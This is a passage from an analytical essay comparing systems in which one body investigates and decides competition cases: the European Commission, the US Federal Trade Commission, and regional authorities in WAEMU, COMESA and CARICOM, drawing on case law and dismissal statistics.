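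Temple Lang prefers the third option, split enforcement, in which the Commission would investigate and then bring the case before the General Court, whose judgment would be the first binding decision. He argues that this needs no treaty change, because the treaty already lets the Council define the functions of the Commission and the Court in competition cases. The judges could hear witnesses on oath and allow cross-examination. Lobbyists could still press Commissioners not to bring a case, but could no longer influence the verdict through them. Companies would also negotiate from a stronger position, because the officials they dealt with could not impose the outcome themselves.

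He acknowledges that the extra work for the Court is a serious disadvantage, but he expects the increase to be modest because judges already have full jurisdiction over fines when firms appeal. That assumes most important decisions already reach the Court. Under his proposal, judges would also have to decide all the cases in which firms now accept the Commission's decision, and settle economic questions that they now leave largely to the Commission.

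Temple Lang sees no obvious reason why one trial should take longer than a Commission decision followed by an appeal. That may be true, but the firm might be able to continue its conduct for longer. A Commission order normally binds the firm while it appeals, unless the Court suspends the order. If only the Court could make the order, the firm could continue until judgment unless the judges imposed interim measures. Temple Lang says that the Court often suspends orders already, so the difference would matter in relatively few cases. It would have mattered in the case of Google's shopping service, discussed below.

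There is also a political obstacle. In general only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so it would have to propose giving up its own power.

### Why a competition fine counts as criminal

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone who faces a criminal charge to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The Commission agrees that it is not such a tribunal, so whether its fines are lawful depends first on whether they are criminal.

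The EU regulation on competition procedure declares that its fines are not criminal. Slater and colleagues trace this to the 1960s, when governments did not want to imply that the European Community had powers over criminal law. But the label cannot settle whether Article 6 applies, because states could then avoid it by renaming their crimes. In *Engel* (1976), a case about discipline in the Dutch army, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg set out three criteria for deciding whether a charge is criminal. The domestic classification of the offence is only the starting point, and the court also considers what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty is.

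The other two criteria strongly support calling competition fines criminal. The rules apply to every firm and protect the public. The Commission sets fines to punish and deter, and raises them for repeat offenders. By Karayanidi's figures, it fined cartel members more than €10 billion between 2007 and mid-2011, before any reductions by the courts. Slater and colleagues report that two companies in a cartel for district heating pipes went into liquidation because of their fines. They also quote Neelie Kroes, then the Competition Commissioner, comparing cartels to theft.

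The *Stenuit* case was also a precedent. A French minister had fined a company 50,000 francs (about €7,600) for breaking competition rules. The European Commission of Human Rights classified the fine as criminal, relying heavily on the maximum penalty of 5% of annual turnover. This body, which was separate from the EU's Commission, screened cases for the Strasbourg court at the time. The company and the French government settled before the court could rule, but in *Jussila* (2006) the court cited *Stenuit* when it listed competition law among the areas to which it had extended the idea of a criminal charge. Wils had already written in 2004 that this conclusion was difficult to deny.

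*Jussila* also gave the Commission a defence of its power to impose fines itself. The Strasbourg court treated a surcharge of roughly €300 on a Finnish taxpayer as criminal, but added that the guarantees of Article 6 do not apply with full strictness outside the "hard core" of criminal law. If competition fines fall outside that core, an administrative authority may impose them first and a court can review them afterwards. Slater and colleagues objected that fines approaching €1 billion, and the Commission's own language about theft, had brought competition law much closer to the core. They wanted an independent tribunal to impose such penalties from the start, or at least a court with full jurisdiction to review them.

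The EU's judges were at first inconsistent on whether competition fines were criminal. In a 2008 judgment the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, denied that they were, partly because calling them criminal would make the law less effective. Slater and colleagues reply that effectiveness is not one of the *Engel* criteria, and point out that the police would secure more theft convictions if they could judge the cases themselves.

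### Menarini and the answer from Luxembourg

The European Court of Human Rights ruled directly on single-body enforcement in *Menarini* (2011). Italy's competition authority had both investigated Menarini Diagnostics over a cartel in diabetes tests and decided the case, fining the company €6 million. The company then lost in the Italian administrative courts.

The judges accepted that the fine was criminal because of its purpose and severity, but found no violation of Article 6. They held that an administrative authority may impose such a penalty if the firm can appeal to a court with full jurisdiction over the facts and the law. They considered that the Italian courts had met this standard because those courts had examined the evidence and could have changed the fine.

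In dissent, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque read the Italian judgments as a review of legality, in which the courts had declined to replace the authority's technical assessments with their own. If he was right, no independent tribunal had decided the technical questions on which guilt depended. The majority agreed with him that full jurisdiction was necessary, but found that Menarini had received it.

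The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took up the question ten weeks later in *KME* and *Chalkor*, two cases about copper tube cartels. The EU had not joined the Convention, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees at least the same protection. The companies argued that the General Court had deferred too much to the Commission. The Court of Justice held that judges may not use the Commission's discretion as a reason to avoid an in-depth review of the law and the facts. However, they do not have to re-examine the whole file on their own initiative. The company has to raise the points it disputes and support them with evidence.

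Although the General Court had repeatedly referred to the Commission's wide discretion in its *KME* judgment, the Court of Justice upheld the result because it considered that the General Court had in fact carried out a full review. In *Schindler* (2013), a case about a cartel of lift manufacturers, the Court of Justice relied on *Menarini* to confirm that the Commission may impose fines itself.

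Wils answered the critics in *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System* (2014), arguing that Article 6 gives no reason to abandon the Commission's system, provided that the General Court really exercises full jurisdiction. He judged this by what judges do in each case, rather than by their general statements about their powers. He still wanted them to avoid misleading statements, since firms also need to see that the review is full. He also denied that the Commission's internal checks reduce the need for full review. In his view, those checks work properly only because officials know that a court may examine everything later.

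Commission leaders drew a broader conclusion from the recent rulings. In 2012 Alexander Italianer, then Director-General for Competition, said the rulings should "put to rest institutional debates". Möllmann objects that respecting fundamental rights is only a minimum, and that a lawful system may still be worse than the alternatives. He notes that Wils himself left room for a wider discussion of costs and effectiveness.

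### Complex economics

Doubt remains about the review of economic evidence. As under the AI Act, judges have unlimited jurisdiction only over the fine and formally review the rest of the decision for legality. For complex economic assessments, they traditionally ask whether the Commission followed the rules, stated the facts accurately and avoided a "manifest error". The European Parliament noticed this gap when the EU was replacing Regulation 17. It accepted that the review of fines satisfied Article 6 but was less certain about the review of the findings behind them.

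Suppose a dominant firm offers a large rebate, and the case depends on whether an equally efficient rival could have matched it. Answering that requires estimating costs and how much business the customer could have moved to the rival. Two economists may reach different results without either making an obvious mistake. A judge who asks only whether the Commission's estimate is defensible lets the Commission, which brought the charge, decide the central question. Such limited review is hard to call full jurisdiction, whatever power the judge has over the fine.

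The EU courts have narrowed the gap by also asking whether the economic evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data, and can support the Commission's conclusions. In 2002, the General Court annulled three decisions prohibiting mergers in *Airtours*, *Schneider Electric* and *Tetra Laval*. These cases show that judges can scrutinise the Commission's economic reasoning closely when they choose to. Möllmann reports that several of the Commission's internal reforms followed these defeats.

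The annulment rate is not a reliable measure of how often the Commission is biased. Firms choose which decisions to challenge, so the appeals are not a fair sample. The rate also depends on both the quality of the decisions and how strictly judges review them, so a low rate could mean that the Commission is usually right or that judges defer to it too readily. An independent reassessment of the same evidence would be more informative, and the *Intel* litigation eventually produced something close to one.

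### Intel: sixteen years after the decision

Intel appealed in 2009, and in June 2014 the General Court upheld the whole decision and the €1.06 billion fine. The court considered rebates for buying only from a dominant firm unlawful by their nature. It therefore did not need to settle the dispute over whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched Intel's prices, a question the Commission had analysed at length.

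The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in September 2017, holding that the General Court should have examined Intel's objections to the economic analysis because the Commission had relied on it. The case returned to the General Court, which in January 2022 found the analysis incomplete and partly wrong and annulled the findings on the rebates. It upheld the finding that Intel's payments to delay or cancel products with rival chips were unlawful, but it could not tell how much of the fine related to those payments, so it annulled the whole fine.

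The Commission could still adopt a new decision. In September 2023 it imposed a new fine of €376 million for the payments alone, which had ended in 2006. The Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal on the rebates in October 2024. In December 2025 the General Court upheld the 2023 decision but reduced the fine to about €237 million.

The Commission's central economic case thus failed once judges examined it closely. The first appeal, which is supposed to make the system fair, had left the errors in place. Intel waited five years for a judgment and almost thirteen for a full examination of the economics. The errors do not prove prosecutorial bias, because neutral officials could have made them too, and the courts also changed their view of what the law required.

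### Google Shopping: upheld after seven years

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Google in November 2010, a year after the first complaint. It suspected that Google was placing its own price comparison service at the top of its search results and pushing competing services down. After attempts to settle failed, the Commission sent a statement of objections in April 2015. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and gave the company 90 days to stop.

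*The European Commission's Google Shopping decision* records widespread claims, some from the US government, of protectionism and bias against American companies. But the courts largely agreed with the Commission. In November 2021 the General Court rejected the part of the decision on effects in the general search market and upheld the rest. It also assessed the fine itself and left the amount unchanged. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024.

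This result reflected well on the Commission as a judge, but the Commission had been slow to protect the market. The conduct had started in January 2008 in Germany and the United Kingdom, the first countries affected, so Google's competitors waited more than nine years for an order. Most of that time passed before any court was involved, so combining the three functions in one body did not make the investigation fast.

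The single body did save time after June 2017. Google had to change its search results that autumn, even though it was appealing the decision. Competitors disputed whether the change was enough. If the Commission had instead brought the case to the General Court in June 2017, and the judges had taken as long as they did over the appeal, no order would have bound Google until November 2021 unless the Court had granted interim measures. But the same arrangement would have let Intel put its economic evidence to independent judges before it owed a fine.

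## The US Federal Trade Commission: judging its own complaints

Nobody can rerun the *Intel* case before a separate court, but the United States offers something close to that experiment. Its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can judge its own charges, while the Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces much of the same competition law but has to prove its cases in court. As a national agency, the FTC has no other governments to consult, but the temptation to uphold its own accusations should be much the same as at the European Commission.

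Congress created the FTC in 1914, partly because it distrusted the courts' handling of antitrust cases. According to *Rates of Dismissal in FTC Competition Cases from 1950-2011* (Durkin, 2013), legislators also wanted a competition policy that did not change with every president. The case for letting one agency investigate, prosecute and decide thus rested on expertise and political independence.

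### From complaint to order

The president appoints the FTC's five commissioners for seven-year terms, with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In *Administrative Litigation at the FTC*, Maureen Ohlhausen describes the procedure as it stood in 2016, when she was a commissioner. After an investigation, the staff lawyers and the agency's economists make separate recommendations, and the commissioners hear the firm's arguments. They can then vote to issue a complaint if they have "reason to believe" that the firm broke the law and that a case would serve the public interest.

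The staff prosecute the complaint before an administrative law judge, who works inside the agency but took no part in the investigation. The judge holds a full trial, at which the firm can cross-examine witnesses, and then issues an initial decision. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners. Gomes notes that the commissioners may not discuss the case with the prosecuting staff while it is pending. However, they need not defer to the judge on facts or law, so they can find against a firm that the judge has cleared. The FTC therefore separates prosecuting from judging at the trial, but the commissioners who voted for the complaint can still make the agency's final decision.

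If the commissioners find a breach, they order the firm to stop, or to undo a merger, but they do not impose a fine at this stage. The firm can appeal to a federal court of appeals in any region where it does business, but that court must accept the commissioners' findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them. A firm facing the FTC gets a better hearing inside the agency than one facing the European Commission, but the courts review the facts less closely afterwards.

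### How often the commissioners clear a firm

Joshua Wright told a Senate subcommittee that for nearly 30 years the commissioners had found a breach in every case they judged (*Statement of Joshua D. Wright*, 2016). He said they upheld the administrative law judge's rulings for the staff and reversed every ruling for the firm. Wright had left the FTC the year before and was working as a law professor and for a law firm. Balto (2013) had made a similar claim about the previous 18 years.

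Ohlhausen's figures contradict Wright's version. She tracked 145 competition and consumer protection cases that the commissioners decided between January 1977 and July 2016, leaving out settlements. They ruled on liability in 143 and dismissed 41 of those, or 29%. In competition cases, they dismissed 40%. Many dismissals had nothing to do with whether the firm was guilty. For example, the FTC dropped a challenge to a hospital merger in 2016 because West Virginia had passed a law to protect such deals. The commissioners dismissed only 23 cases, or 16%, on the merits.

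Five of the 23 cases fell within Wright's 30-year period. In three of them, the commissioners agreed with a judge who had ruled for the firm, and in the other two they cleared a firm that the judge had found liable. But all five date from 1989 to 1995. From then until Ohlhausen's study ended in 2016, the commissioners did not clear any firm on the merits, so Balto's narrower claim is largely correct.

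Durkin went back further, to 1950, and looked only at competition cases. She counted 115 dismissals on the merits among 621 decisions up to 2011, or 19%. The rate was between 14% and 21% in most decades, but it rose to 38% in the 1980s and fell to zero from 2000 to 2011. In 1989 an American Bar Association committee relied on the unusually high rate for the 1980s when it recommended, with "some uneasiness", that the FTC keep both functions.

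Wright's claim about overruled judges also needs correcting. Over Ohlhausen's whole period, the judges dismissed 35 cases, and the commissioners overturned 19 of those dismissals (54%). The judges found a breach in another 95 cases, and the commissioners dismissed 11 of those (about 12%). The commissioners were far more likely to overrule a judge who had rejected the complaint than one who had upheld it. A biased reviewer would produce this gap, but a neutral one might too if the FTC charged only firms with strong evidence against them, because most of the judges' dismissals would then be mistakes and most of their findings of a breach would be correct.

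Coate and Kleit tried to separate these explanations in an FTC working paper on merger cases that had gone through a full trial. They found that both the merits and institutional factors affected the commissioners' decisions.

### Does it matter who voted for the complaint?

If commissioners tend to defend their own complaints, they should be more willing to dismiss those they inherited. Durkin compared cases that began under a president of one party and ended under a president of the other with cases that began and ended under the same party. In the Kennedy and Johnson years, the commissioners dismissed 19% of the inherited cases on the merits and 6% of the others. Under Eisenhower and Reagan, the difference was not statistically significant. Durkin treats the pattern as a possible sign of political influence, but reluctance to abandon one's own complaint would also produce it.

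Ohlhausen found the opposite. The commissioners dismissed 33% of cases when the majority that had voted for the complaint was still in place, and 27% when it was not. But she counted dismissals for any reason, including changes in the law. Only about 40 cases had an unchanged majority, so a gap of six percentage points is weak evidence of bias in either direction.

Ohlhausen's figures on turnover are more useful. In 72% of all the cases, the majority that brought the case had gone by the time of the decision, mainly because the cases took so long. The Bar Association's committee had counted this turnover as a safeguard. But delay had separated the accusers from the judges only by accident, and that protection was lost when the FTC sped up its procedure. In the last ten years of her study, the same majority brought and decided 90% of the cases.

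### Weak cases and strong cases

Ohlhausen defends the recent record mainly by arguing that the FTC had learned to choose its cases. It often closes investigations without a complaint, and it brought far fewer administrative cases than in the 1970s and 1980s. If weak cases drop out before trial, a high rate of findings against firms is not a sign of bias. Her data can be used to test this, because other people also judged the same kind of case.

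| Period | Competition cases the staff lost before the administrative law judge | Competition appeals on liability that the FTC won |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1986 | 12 of 30 | 36% |
| 1987–1996 | 5 of 8 | 33% |
| 1997–2006 | 5 of 10 | 71% |
| 2007–2016 | 0 of 4 | 100% |

The last row supports her. The judges found at least one breach in every competition case, and the courts upheld the FTC in every appeal, so the commissioners were not alone in thinking these firms had broken the law. However, there were very few cases and appeals.

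The row above it is harder to explain by good case selection. A judge who had heard the evidence ruled for the firm in half of the cases, yet the commissioners cleared none of these firms on the merits. The courts later upheld most of the FTC's competition decisions from that decade, but they had to defer to the commissioners on the facts. Across the whole study, the FTC won 64% of liability appeals when the commissioners had agreed with the judge and 43% when they had overruled a judge to find a breach. The second figure rests on only 14 appeals, but it suggests that the judge's rulings for firms often had merit.

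The selection argument also leaves out firms that settle. Most FTC enforcement ends in a negotiated agreement, called a consent decree, and neither Ohlhausen nor Durkin counted these. Wright argues that firms negotiate knowing they will probably lose inside the agency, so some may accept restrictions on conduct that harmed nobody. A count of trials therefore cannot show whether a case with little evidence ended before trial because the FTC dropped it, which would be to the agency's credit, or because the firm settled, which would be a drawback of letting the agency judge its own complaints.

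### Agency decisions and trial judges on appeal

Wright concluded that the FTC does worse on appeal than federal trial judges, most of whom are generalists. If combined powers produce expert decisions, it should do at least as well. Law360's *FTC Gets Beat Up On Appeal, Wright Says In Call For Clarity* reports his finding that appeal courts reversed the FTC's antitrust decisions four times more often than those of federal judges. Ohlhausen summarises his work with Angela Diveley, which also found that firms were 14% more likely to appeal against the FTC. Durkin found that courts reversed 20% of the FTC's competition orders in the 1990s and 22% in the 2000s, compared with about 13% of all federal agency decisions between 1997 and 2011.

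These comparisons weaken the claim to superior expertise more than they show bias. Congress meant the FTC to develop the law where it was unsettled, and decisions on new questions are more likely to be overturned on appeal. An appeal court can also be wrong. In 2005, an appeal court overturned the FTC's decision against Schering-Plough, a drug company that had paid a competitor to settle a patent dispute and delay a cheaper version of its product. In 2013, the Supreme Court rejected that court's test and accepted the FTC's view that such payments can be illegal. Firms can also choose among appeal courts, and will naturally prefer one whose earlier rulings help them.

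### The Justice Department next door

The two agencies divide competition cases mostly by industry, with the FTC taking industries such as supermarkets and oil, and the Justice Department taking others such as airlines and banking. At the Justice Department, the head of the Antitrust Division decides alone whether to sue. The division has managed without the power to judge, so separating prosecution from judging is clearly workable for complicated economic cases. Gomes reports that the division had 851 staff in 2011, against 536 working on competition at the FTC, but the division's figure includes staff for criminal prosecution, which the FTC cannot undertake.

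The FTC often goes to court as well. To stop a merger while its own case is pending, it has to ask a federal judge for an injunction. According to Gomes, most FTC merger cases end with that judge's ruling because the court is much faster than the agency's internal trial. Between 1975 and 1988, an FTC administrative case took 28 months on average. Combining the functions therefore did not give the FTC the speed often expected of a single body.

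Running both systems side by side has created its own unfairness. Since a 2008 ruling about the grocery chain Whole Foods, an influential appeal court has allowed the FTC to obtain an injunction by raising "serious questions" about a merger. The Justice Department has to meet a stricter test, so two similar mergers can face different odds depending on what the companies sell.

In a recent case, the FTC accused Intuit of advertising its tax software, TurboTax, as free when most taxpayers had to pay. According to the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, the FTC first asked a judge in California for an injunction and lost. It then dropped the lawsuit and brought the case before its own administrative law judge, who ruled against Intuit, and three commissioners agreed. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the California judge was deciding whether to issue a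 temporary order, not whether Intuit had broken the law. Still, the Justice Department could not have taken a case it lost in court to a tribunal of its own.

### Withrow and Axon: is the combination unfair in itself?

American courts have rarely accepted that an agency is unfair simply because it judges its own complaints. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a doctor objected that the Wisconsin medical board investigating him would also decide whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court unanimously held that combining the two roles does not by itself make a hearing unfair. It presumed that officials are honest and required a challenger to show a real risk of bias in the particular case. Seven years later, when a firm raised the same objection to the FTC, the Fifth Circuit called it the firm's weakest argument. Under this rule, a firm would probably lose its challenge even if it showed that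 the FTC had always found against firms, because that would not show how the commissioners approached its own case.

*Axon v. FTC* (2023) allowed firms to challenge the constitutionality of the FTC's structure before the agency rules on their case. Axon, which makes body cameras for the police, had bought a competitor, and the FTC challenged the deal. Axon sued to stop the proceedings, claiming that the agency's combined powers and the job protection of its administrative law judges were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a firm may take such arguments straight to a federal trial court, because a later appeal cannot undo the harm of appearing before an unlawful tribunal. The justices did not decide whether Axon's arguments were correct.

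### Jarkesy and the right to a jury

The next challenge succeeded on a ground specific to the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, had fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment to the Constitution entitled him to a jury trial, because the charge resembled an ordinary fraud claim and the fine was meant to punish.

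In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit extended this reasoning to the FTC in the Intuit case, even though the agency had issued a cease-and-desist order rather than a fine. Judge Edith Jones (2026) wrote for the court that it was unconstitutional for an administrative law judge to hear a deceptive advertising claim. The court cancelled the order, and Kelley Drye's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FTC's Cease and Desist Order Against Intuit* notes that another judge wrote separately to question the FTC's whole structure. The ruling is binding only in the Fifth Circuit's states, but a firm that advertises nationwide can usually appeal there.

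The right to a civil jury comes from American legal history, and a supranational body would not have to provide juries unless its founders chose to require them. The concern about who imposes a punishment is more general, and it also arose in Europe in *Menarini*.

### Slaughter and the end of protected commissioners

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Slaughter was given none of these reasons and was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. A federal judge ruled in her favour in July 2025, but in September the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while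 it considered the case. BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports that Justice Kagan warned at the time that the president could now extinguish such agencies' "bipartisanship and independence".

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority held that the FTC uses executive power when it writes rules, sues firms and judges cases. Because the constitution gives all executive power to the president, the majority reasoned, the president must be able to dismiss the people who run the agency. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners, but left open whether administrative law judges can keep their own protection.

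This argument concerns the American presidency and would not bind an authority that states created by treaty. It is also not an objection to combined powers, since the majority would have reached the same result if the FTC had only prosecuted, and it left the commissioners' power to judge in place.

The practical effect on that power is large, though. Durkin had suggested that some bias from combining these functions might be acceptable if it kept politics out of enforcement. After *Slaughter*, firms may face the bias without that protection, since a president who wants a particular result can remove the commissioners who stand in the way. Congress could make this harder, for instance by requiring a supermajority of commissioners for each decision, but the Congressional Research Service cautions that such rules might leave an agency slow or unable to act. At a conference on the FTC's future,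 former chairman William Kovacic urged the agency's supporters to stop mourning and look for ways to work within the new limits, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteurs Report The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

The president has long controlled the Justice Department officials who bring antitrust cases, but they still have to persuade a judge whom he cannot dismiss. At the FTC, he can now dismiss the commissioners, who both vote to issue complaints and decide them. A firm reaches a judge with lifetime tenure only on appeal, after the commissioners have largely settled the facts.

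## Regional competition authorities in Africa and the Caribbean

Several groups of smaller or poorer states have also given a regional body power over competition cases, though these bodies have far less money than the European Commission or the FTC. The West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU) went furthest, giving its Commission sole power to punish cartels in its eight member countries. The 21-member Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) funds its competition authority partly from merger fees. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) competition commission divided itself into one panel that investigates and another that judges.

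### The opinion that shut out national authorities

The WAEMU treaty of 1994 bans cartels, abuse of a dominant position and state subsidies that distort competition. The WAEMU Commission has to apply these rules under the supervision of a Court of Justice, but the treaty is unclear on whether member states may enforce them too. The Commission asked the court, which answered on 27 June 2000 in Opinion 003/2000.

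The court held that the Commission has sole jurisdiction over anticompetitive conduct, whether or not it affects trade between member states, according to UNCTAD's *Preparatory Report for the Ex Post Review of the Competition Policy* (2020), a study for the United Nations trade and development body. The court urged the Commission and national authorities to cooperate but left the national authorities no cases to decide.

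This monopoly is wider than the European Commission's under Regulation 17, which covered only exemptions. If bakers in one West African town agreed to fix the price of bread, only the Commission in Ouagadougou could punish them.

WAEMU's ministers adopted detailed rules in May 2002, including a notification system much like the one the EU voted to abolish later that year. But WAEMU never received as many filings as Europe did. UNCTAD explains that the WAEMU Commission punished so few firms that the others had little reason to notify their agreements. Multinational companies planning mergers were an exception, because they wanted legal certainty. A filing rule seems to overload an authority only if firms think it is risky not to file.

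### Five officials and one fine

In a WAEMU case, the Commission usually starts by hiring national officials to gather evidence in their own countries. Its Competition Directorate then drafts a decision and sends it to an advisory committee with two officials from each member state. Next, the heads of the commissioners' private offices discuss the draft, and then the eight commissioners, one from each country, decide the case together. They can impose a fine of 500,000 to 100 million CFA francs (roughly €760 to €150,000), or a larger one of up to 10% of the firm's turnover or assets.

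The WAEMU Commission told UNCTAD that it had four lawyers, one economist and a competition budget of just under €600,000. The European Commission had about thirty times as many investigators in 1998 and still considered itself overloaded. WAEMU's officials were responsible for markets in eight countries but could spend no more than 60 days a year on missions outside the office.

The Commission made eight competition decisions between 2007 and late 2019, five of them concerning government measures. It fined a firm only once, in 2019, when it ordered SONABHY, a state-owned fuel company in Burkina Faso, to pay 50 million CFA francs (about €76,000) for favouring one gas distributor over others.

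The Commission was also slow to decide cases that its staff had finished investigating. Afronomicslaw's *The Experience of West African Economic and Monetary Union (WAEMU)* (2021) counts 49 cases between 2003 and the end of 2020. The Commission had made a final decision in 12, and another 14 had been investigated and were waiting for the commissioners to decide. It was still investigating 16 and had closed seven, some because they had run out of time.

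UNCTAD blames this on irregular meetings and on the extra stage with the commissioners' private offices. Amadou Dieng, who co-wrote the study, used to run WAEMU's competition department, so he had some reason to blame the commissioners. But the number of finished cases waiting supports his view, since more investigators would only have added to them.

### Ruling against governments

The Commission has ruled against member states. In 2010 it told Senegal to withdraw a standard for edible oil that its customs officers had used to block palm oil from Côte d'Ivoire. The next year it upheld Senegal's complaint that Togo had given the airline ASKY unlawful tax privileges. It also ruled Senegal's tax exemptions for a cement company unlawful, even though a regional mining code appeared to protect them.

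National authorities would have struggled to make such decisions. According to UNCTAD, governments could influence these authorities through appointments, staffing and funding, and many complainants went to the Commission because they had found no remedy at home. This is the best evidence from West Africa for a supranational authority. The effect of the decisions is less clear. In the cement case, the Commission did not order the company to repay the aid, although the sum was large. UNCTAD recommended a system to check whether states and firms complied with decisions.

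Some governments and firms changed their behaviour before the Commission reached a decision. Afronomicslaw reports that Benin adjusted a cement producer's tax exemptions during an investigation, and that an aircraft handling company at Abidjan airport repaid customers it had overcharged. A count of decisions therefore understates the Commission's influence, though outsiders can seldom tell whether an investigation caused such a change.

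The WAEMU Court of Justice has had little opportunity to correct the Commission. By 2020 it had ruled in only three competition cases, and it decided the first two on deadlines and jurisdiction. In the third, competitors challenged the Commission's 2008 approval of a merger in Côte d'Ivoire's palm oil industry. The court upheld the approval almost ten years later, in May 2018. It described the Commission as the union's designated expert on competition and held that it did not have to verify the merging firms' claims.

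That is much less than the in-depth review that European judges require when a firm faces a fine. The comparison is inexact because the West African court was reviewing an approval rather than a penalty. The court also has full jurisdiction over fines, and the appeal against the SONABHY decision gave it a chance to use that power.

### What national authorities do instead

After the 2000 opinion, national authorities could still investigate and pass their findings to the Commission, but few did. They gave priority to cases they could settle or punish with fines themselves, such as unfair trading. Over two years, Benin reported 500 cases outside competition law proper and Niger reported 700. By UNCTAD's count, only five to seven purely national competition cases had ever reached the Commission.

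This left a gap in enforcement that more cooperation could not easily close. Local monopolies and rigged bids for public contracts often hurt consumers most directly, but the Commission had no staff to pursue them and national authorities had no power to punish them. Governments were also slow to adapt their laws. The 2002 rules gave them about six months, but the first new law came in 2013, in Côte d'Ivoire. In 2020 Guinea-Bissau still had no competition law.

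### Reform in West Africa

WAEMU has long known about these problems. A first UNCTAD review in 2007 recommended reorganising the national authorities. In 2012 the Commission discussed with national experts whether to share its powers and whether to set up an autonomous competition agency, which would have investigated cases and drafted decisions for the commissioners to adopt. The plan seemed unrealistic because the agency would have been expensive and added another body above the member states.

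UNCTAD's 2020 study proposed letting national authorities decide smaller cases once they were independent enough. To reduce the backlog, it suggested letting the Commission's president sign decisions proposed by the competition commissioner, without a meeting of all eight commissioners. This would probably be faster, but the commissioner whose department investigated the case would need to convince only one colleague, which would remove most of the outside scrutiny a case gets before the decision.

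In July 2020 the court confirmed its earlier opinion and, according to Afronomicslaw, stressed that sharing the power to decide would require a treaty change. By April 2024 the Commission had begun but not finished work on new rules. In Financial Afrik's *Entretien avec le professeur Filiga Michel Sawadogo* (2024), the competition commissioner said the reform would divide powers with the member states and require firms to notify mergers above set thresholds. He also said the average case now took two and a half years, down from six, though his department still had few staff.

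### COMESA and the merger fee

COMESA's competition commission separates investigation from decision-making internally. Under its 2004 regulations, its staff investigate and a committee of three board members makes the first decision, which a firm can appeal to the full board.

Merging companies pay the commission a filing fee, which it shares with the member states. Such fees give a regional authority income without yearly requests to governments, which is why UNCTAD recommended them to WAEMU. But the authority may then profit from requiring more filings. When COMESA's merger control began in 2013, the financial threshold was zero and the fee could reach $500,000. Companies and their lawyers objected that deals with little effect on the region could require an expensive filing. In 2015 COMESA raised the thresholds above zero and lowered the maximum fee.

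Fees can also lead an authority to favour merger filings, which bring in money, over cartel investigations, which cost money and may find nothing. This does not prove that COMESA neglected cartels, but an authority that depends on fees needs other income to investigate firms that would never file.

COMESA replaced its 2004 regulations on 5 December 2025. Under the old system, firms had to notify a merger within 30 days of deciding on it, as Mondaq's *COMESA Merger Control* explains, but they could complete the deal before the commission approved it. They now generally have to wait for approval. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the new rules include separate financial thresholds for digital markets and allow the commission to consider the public interest. According to HSF Kramer's *New COMESA competition and consumer regulations adopted with immediate effect*, the public interest now extends to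 environmental protection.

The waiting rule makes the commission's capacity more important because a slow review now holds up every deal above the thresholds, including harmless ones. Under the old system, the risk of a slow review was that the commission would have to undo a completed merger. The public interest test also gives the officials who decide more discretion, which makes their independence more important.

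The new regulations also make the commission the only authority that reviews mergers covered by the regional rules, and they enforce this against governments in an unusual way. Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026* (2026) reports that a member state that departs from this principle loses its share of the filing fees. COMESA can therefore put pressure on a government without first winning a court case against it. How well this works will depend on whether the government values the lost fees more than control over a merger it cares about.

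### Trinidad Cement and the two panels

The Caribbean Community's founding treaty, the Revised Treaty of Chaguaramas, empowers the CARICOM Competition Commission to investigate suspected breaches and to rule on them after a hearing, which the treaty calls an enquiry. The Caribbean Court of Justice's *CCJ Dismisses TCL's Claim Against Competition Commission* (2012) reports that the commission split into an Investigating Panel and an Adjudicating Panel for its first case, and that the Investigating Panel began investigating Trinidad Cement Limited without telling the company.

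The investigation began in December 2009. Trinidad Cement said it did not learn of the investigation until 2 September 2011, according to Competition Policy International's *Trinidad Cement Limited Granted Application to Challenge Cement Trade Report*. Two months later, the company asked the Caribbean Court of Justice for permission to sue. It argued that the commission should have notified and consulted it before investigating, and that CARICOM's trade ministers had never properly made the request for an investigation that the treaty required.

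The commission replied that nobody could challenge an investigation in court before it led to a ruling. The judges rejected this argument in November 2012. According to the summary in UWI Cave Hill TradeLab Clinic's *Trinidad Cement Limited v The Competition Commission* (2021), they held that the court can review everything a body created by the treaty does, including how it investigates.

But the judges also held that the company had come to court too early, because it should first have taken its complaints about the Investigating Panel to the Adjudicating Panel. A firm may skip that step only if waiting would be manifestly unfair or unreasonable. In the United States, by contrast, a firm can take an objection to an agency's structure straight to court under *Axon*. The Caribbean approach keeps the court from having to hear a dispute at every stage, but a firm has to bring its first complaint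 about the investigators to their colleagues.

The court also decided the company's other arguments because the case was the first of its kind. It found that the target of an investigation has no right to notice or consultation before it starts, since a warning could make it less effective. Trinidad Cement had also not shown that the secrecy harmed it. The judges accepted that the ministers' resolution was badly drafted but were satisfied that the ministers had meant to request an investigation. They dismissed the claim and later awarded the commission its costs.

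The ruling may have limited relevance to single-body enforcement, because Trinidad Cement complained about notice and the ministers' request, and the judges did not have to decide whether two panels of one commission are separate enough. The ministers' role raises another concern, because a commission that needs a request from them cannot easily pursue a company they want to protect.

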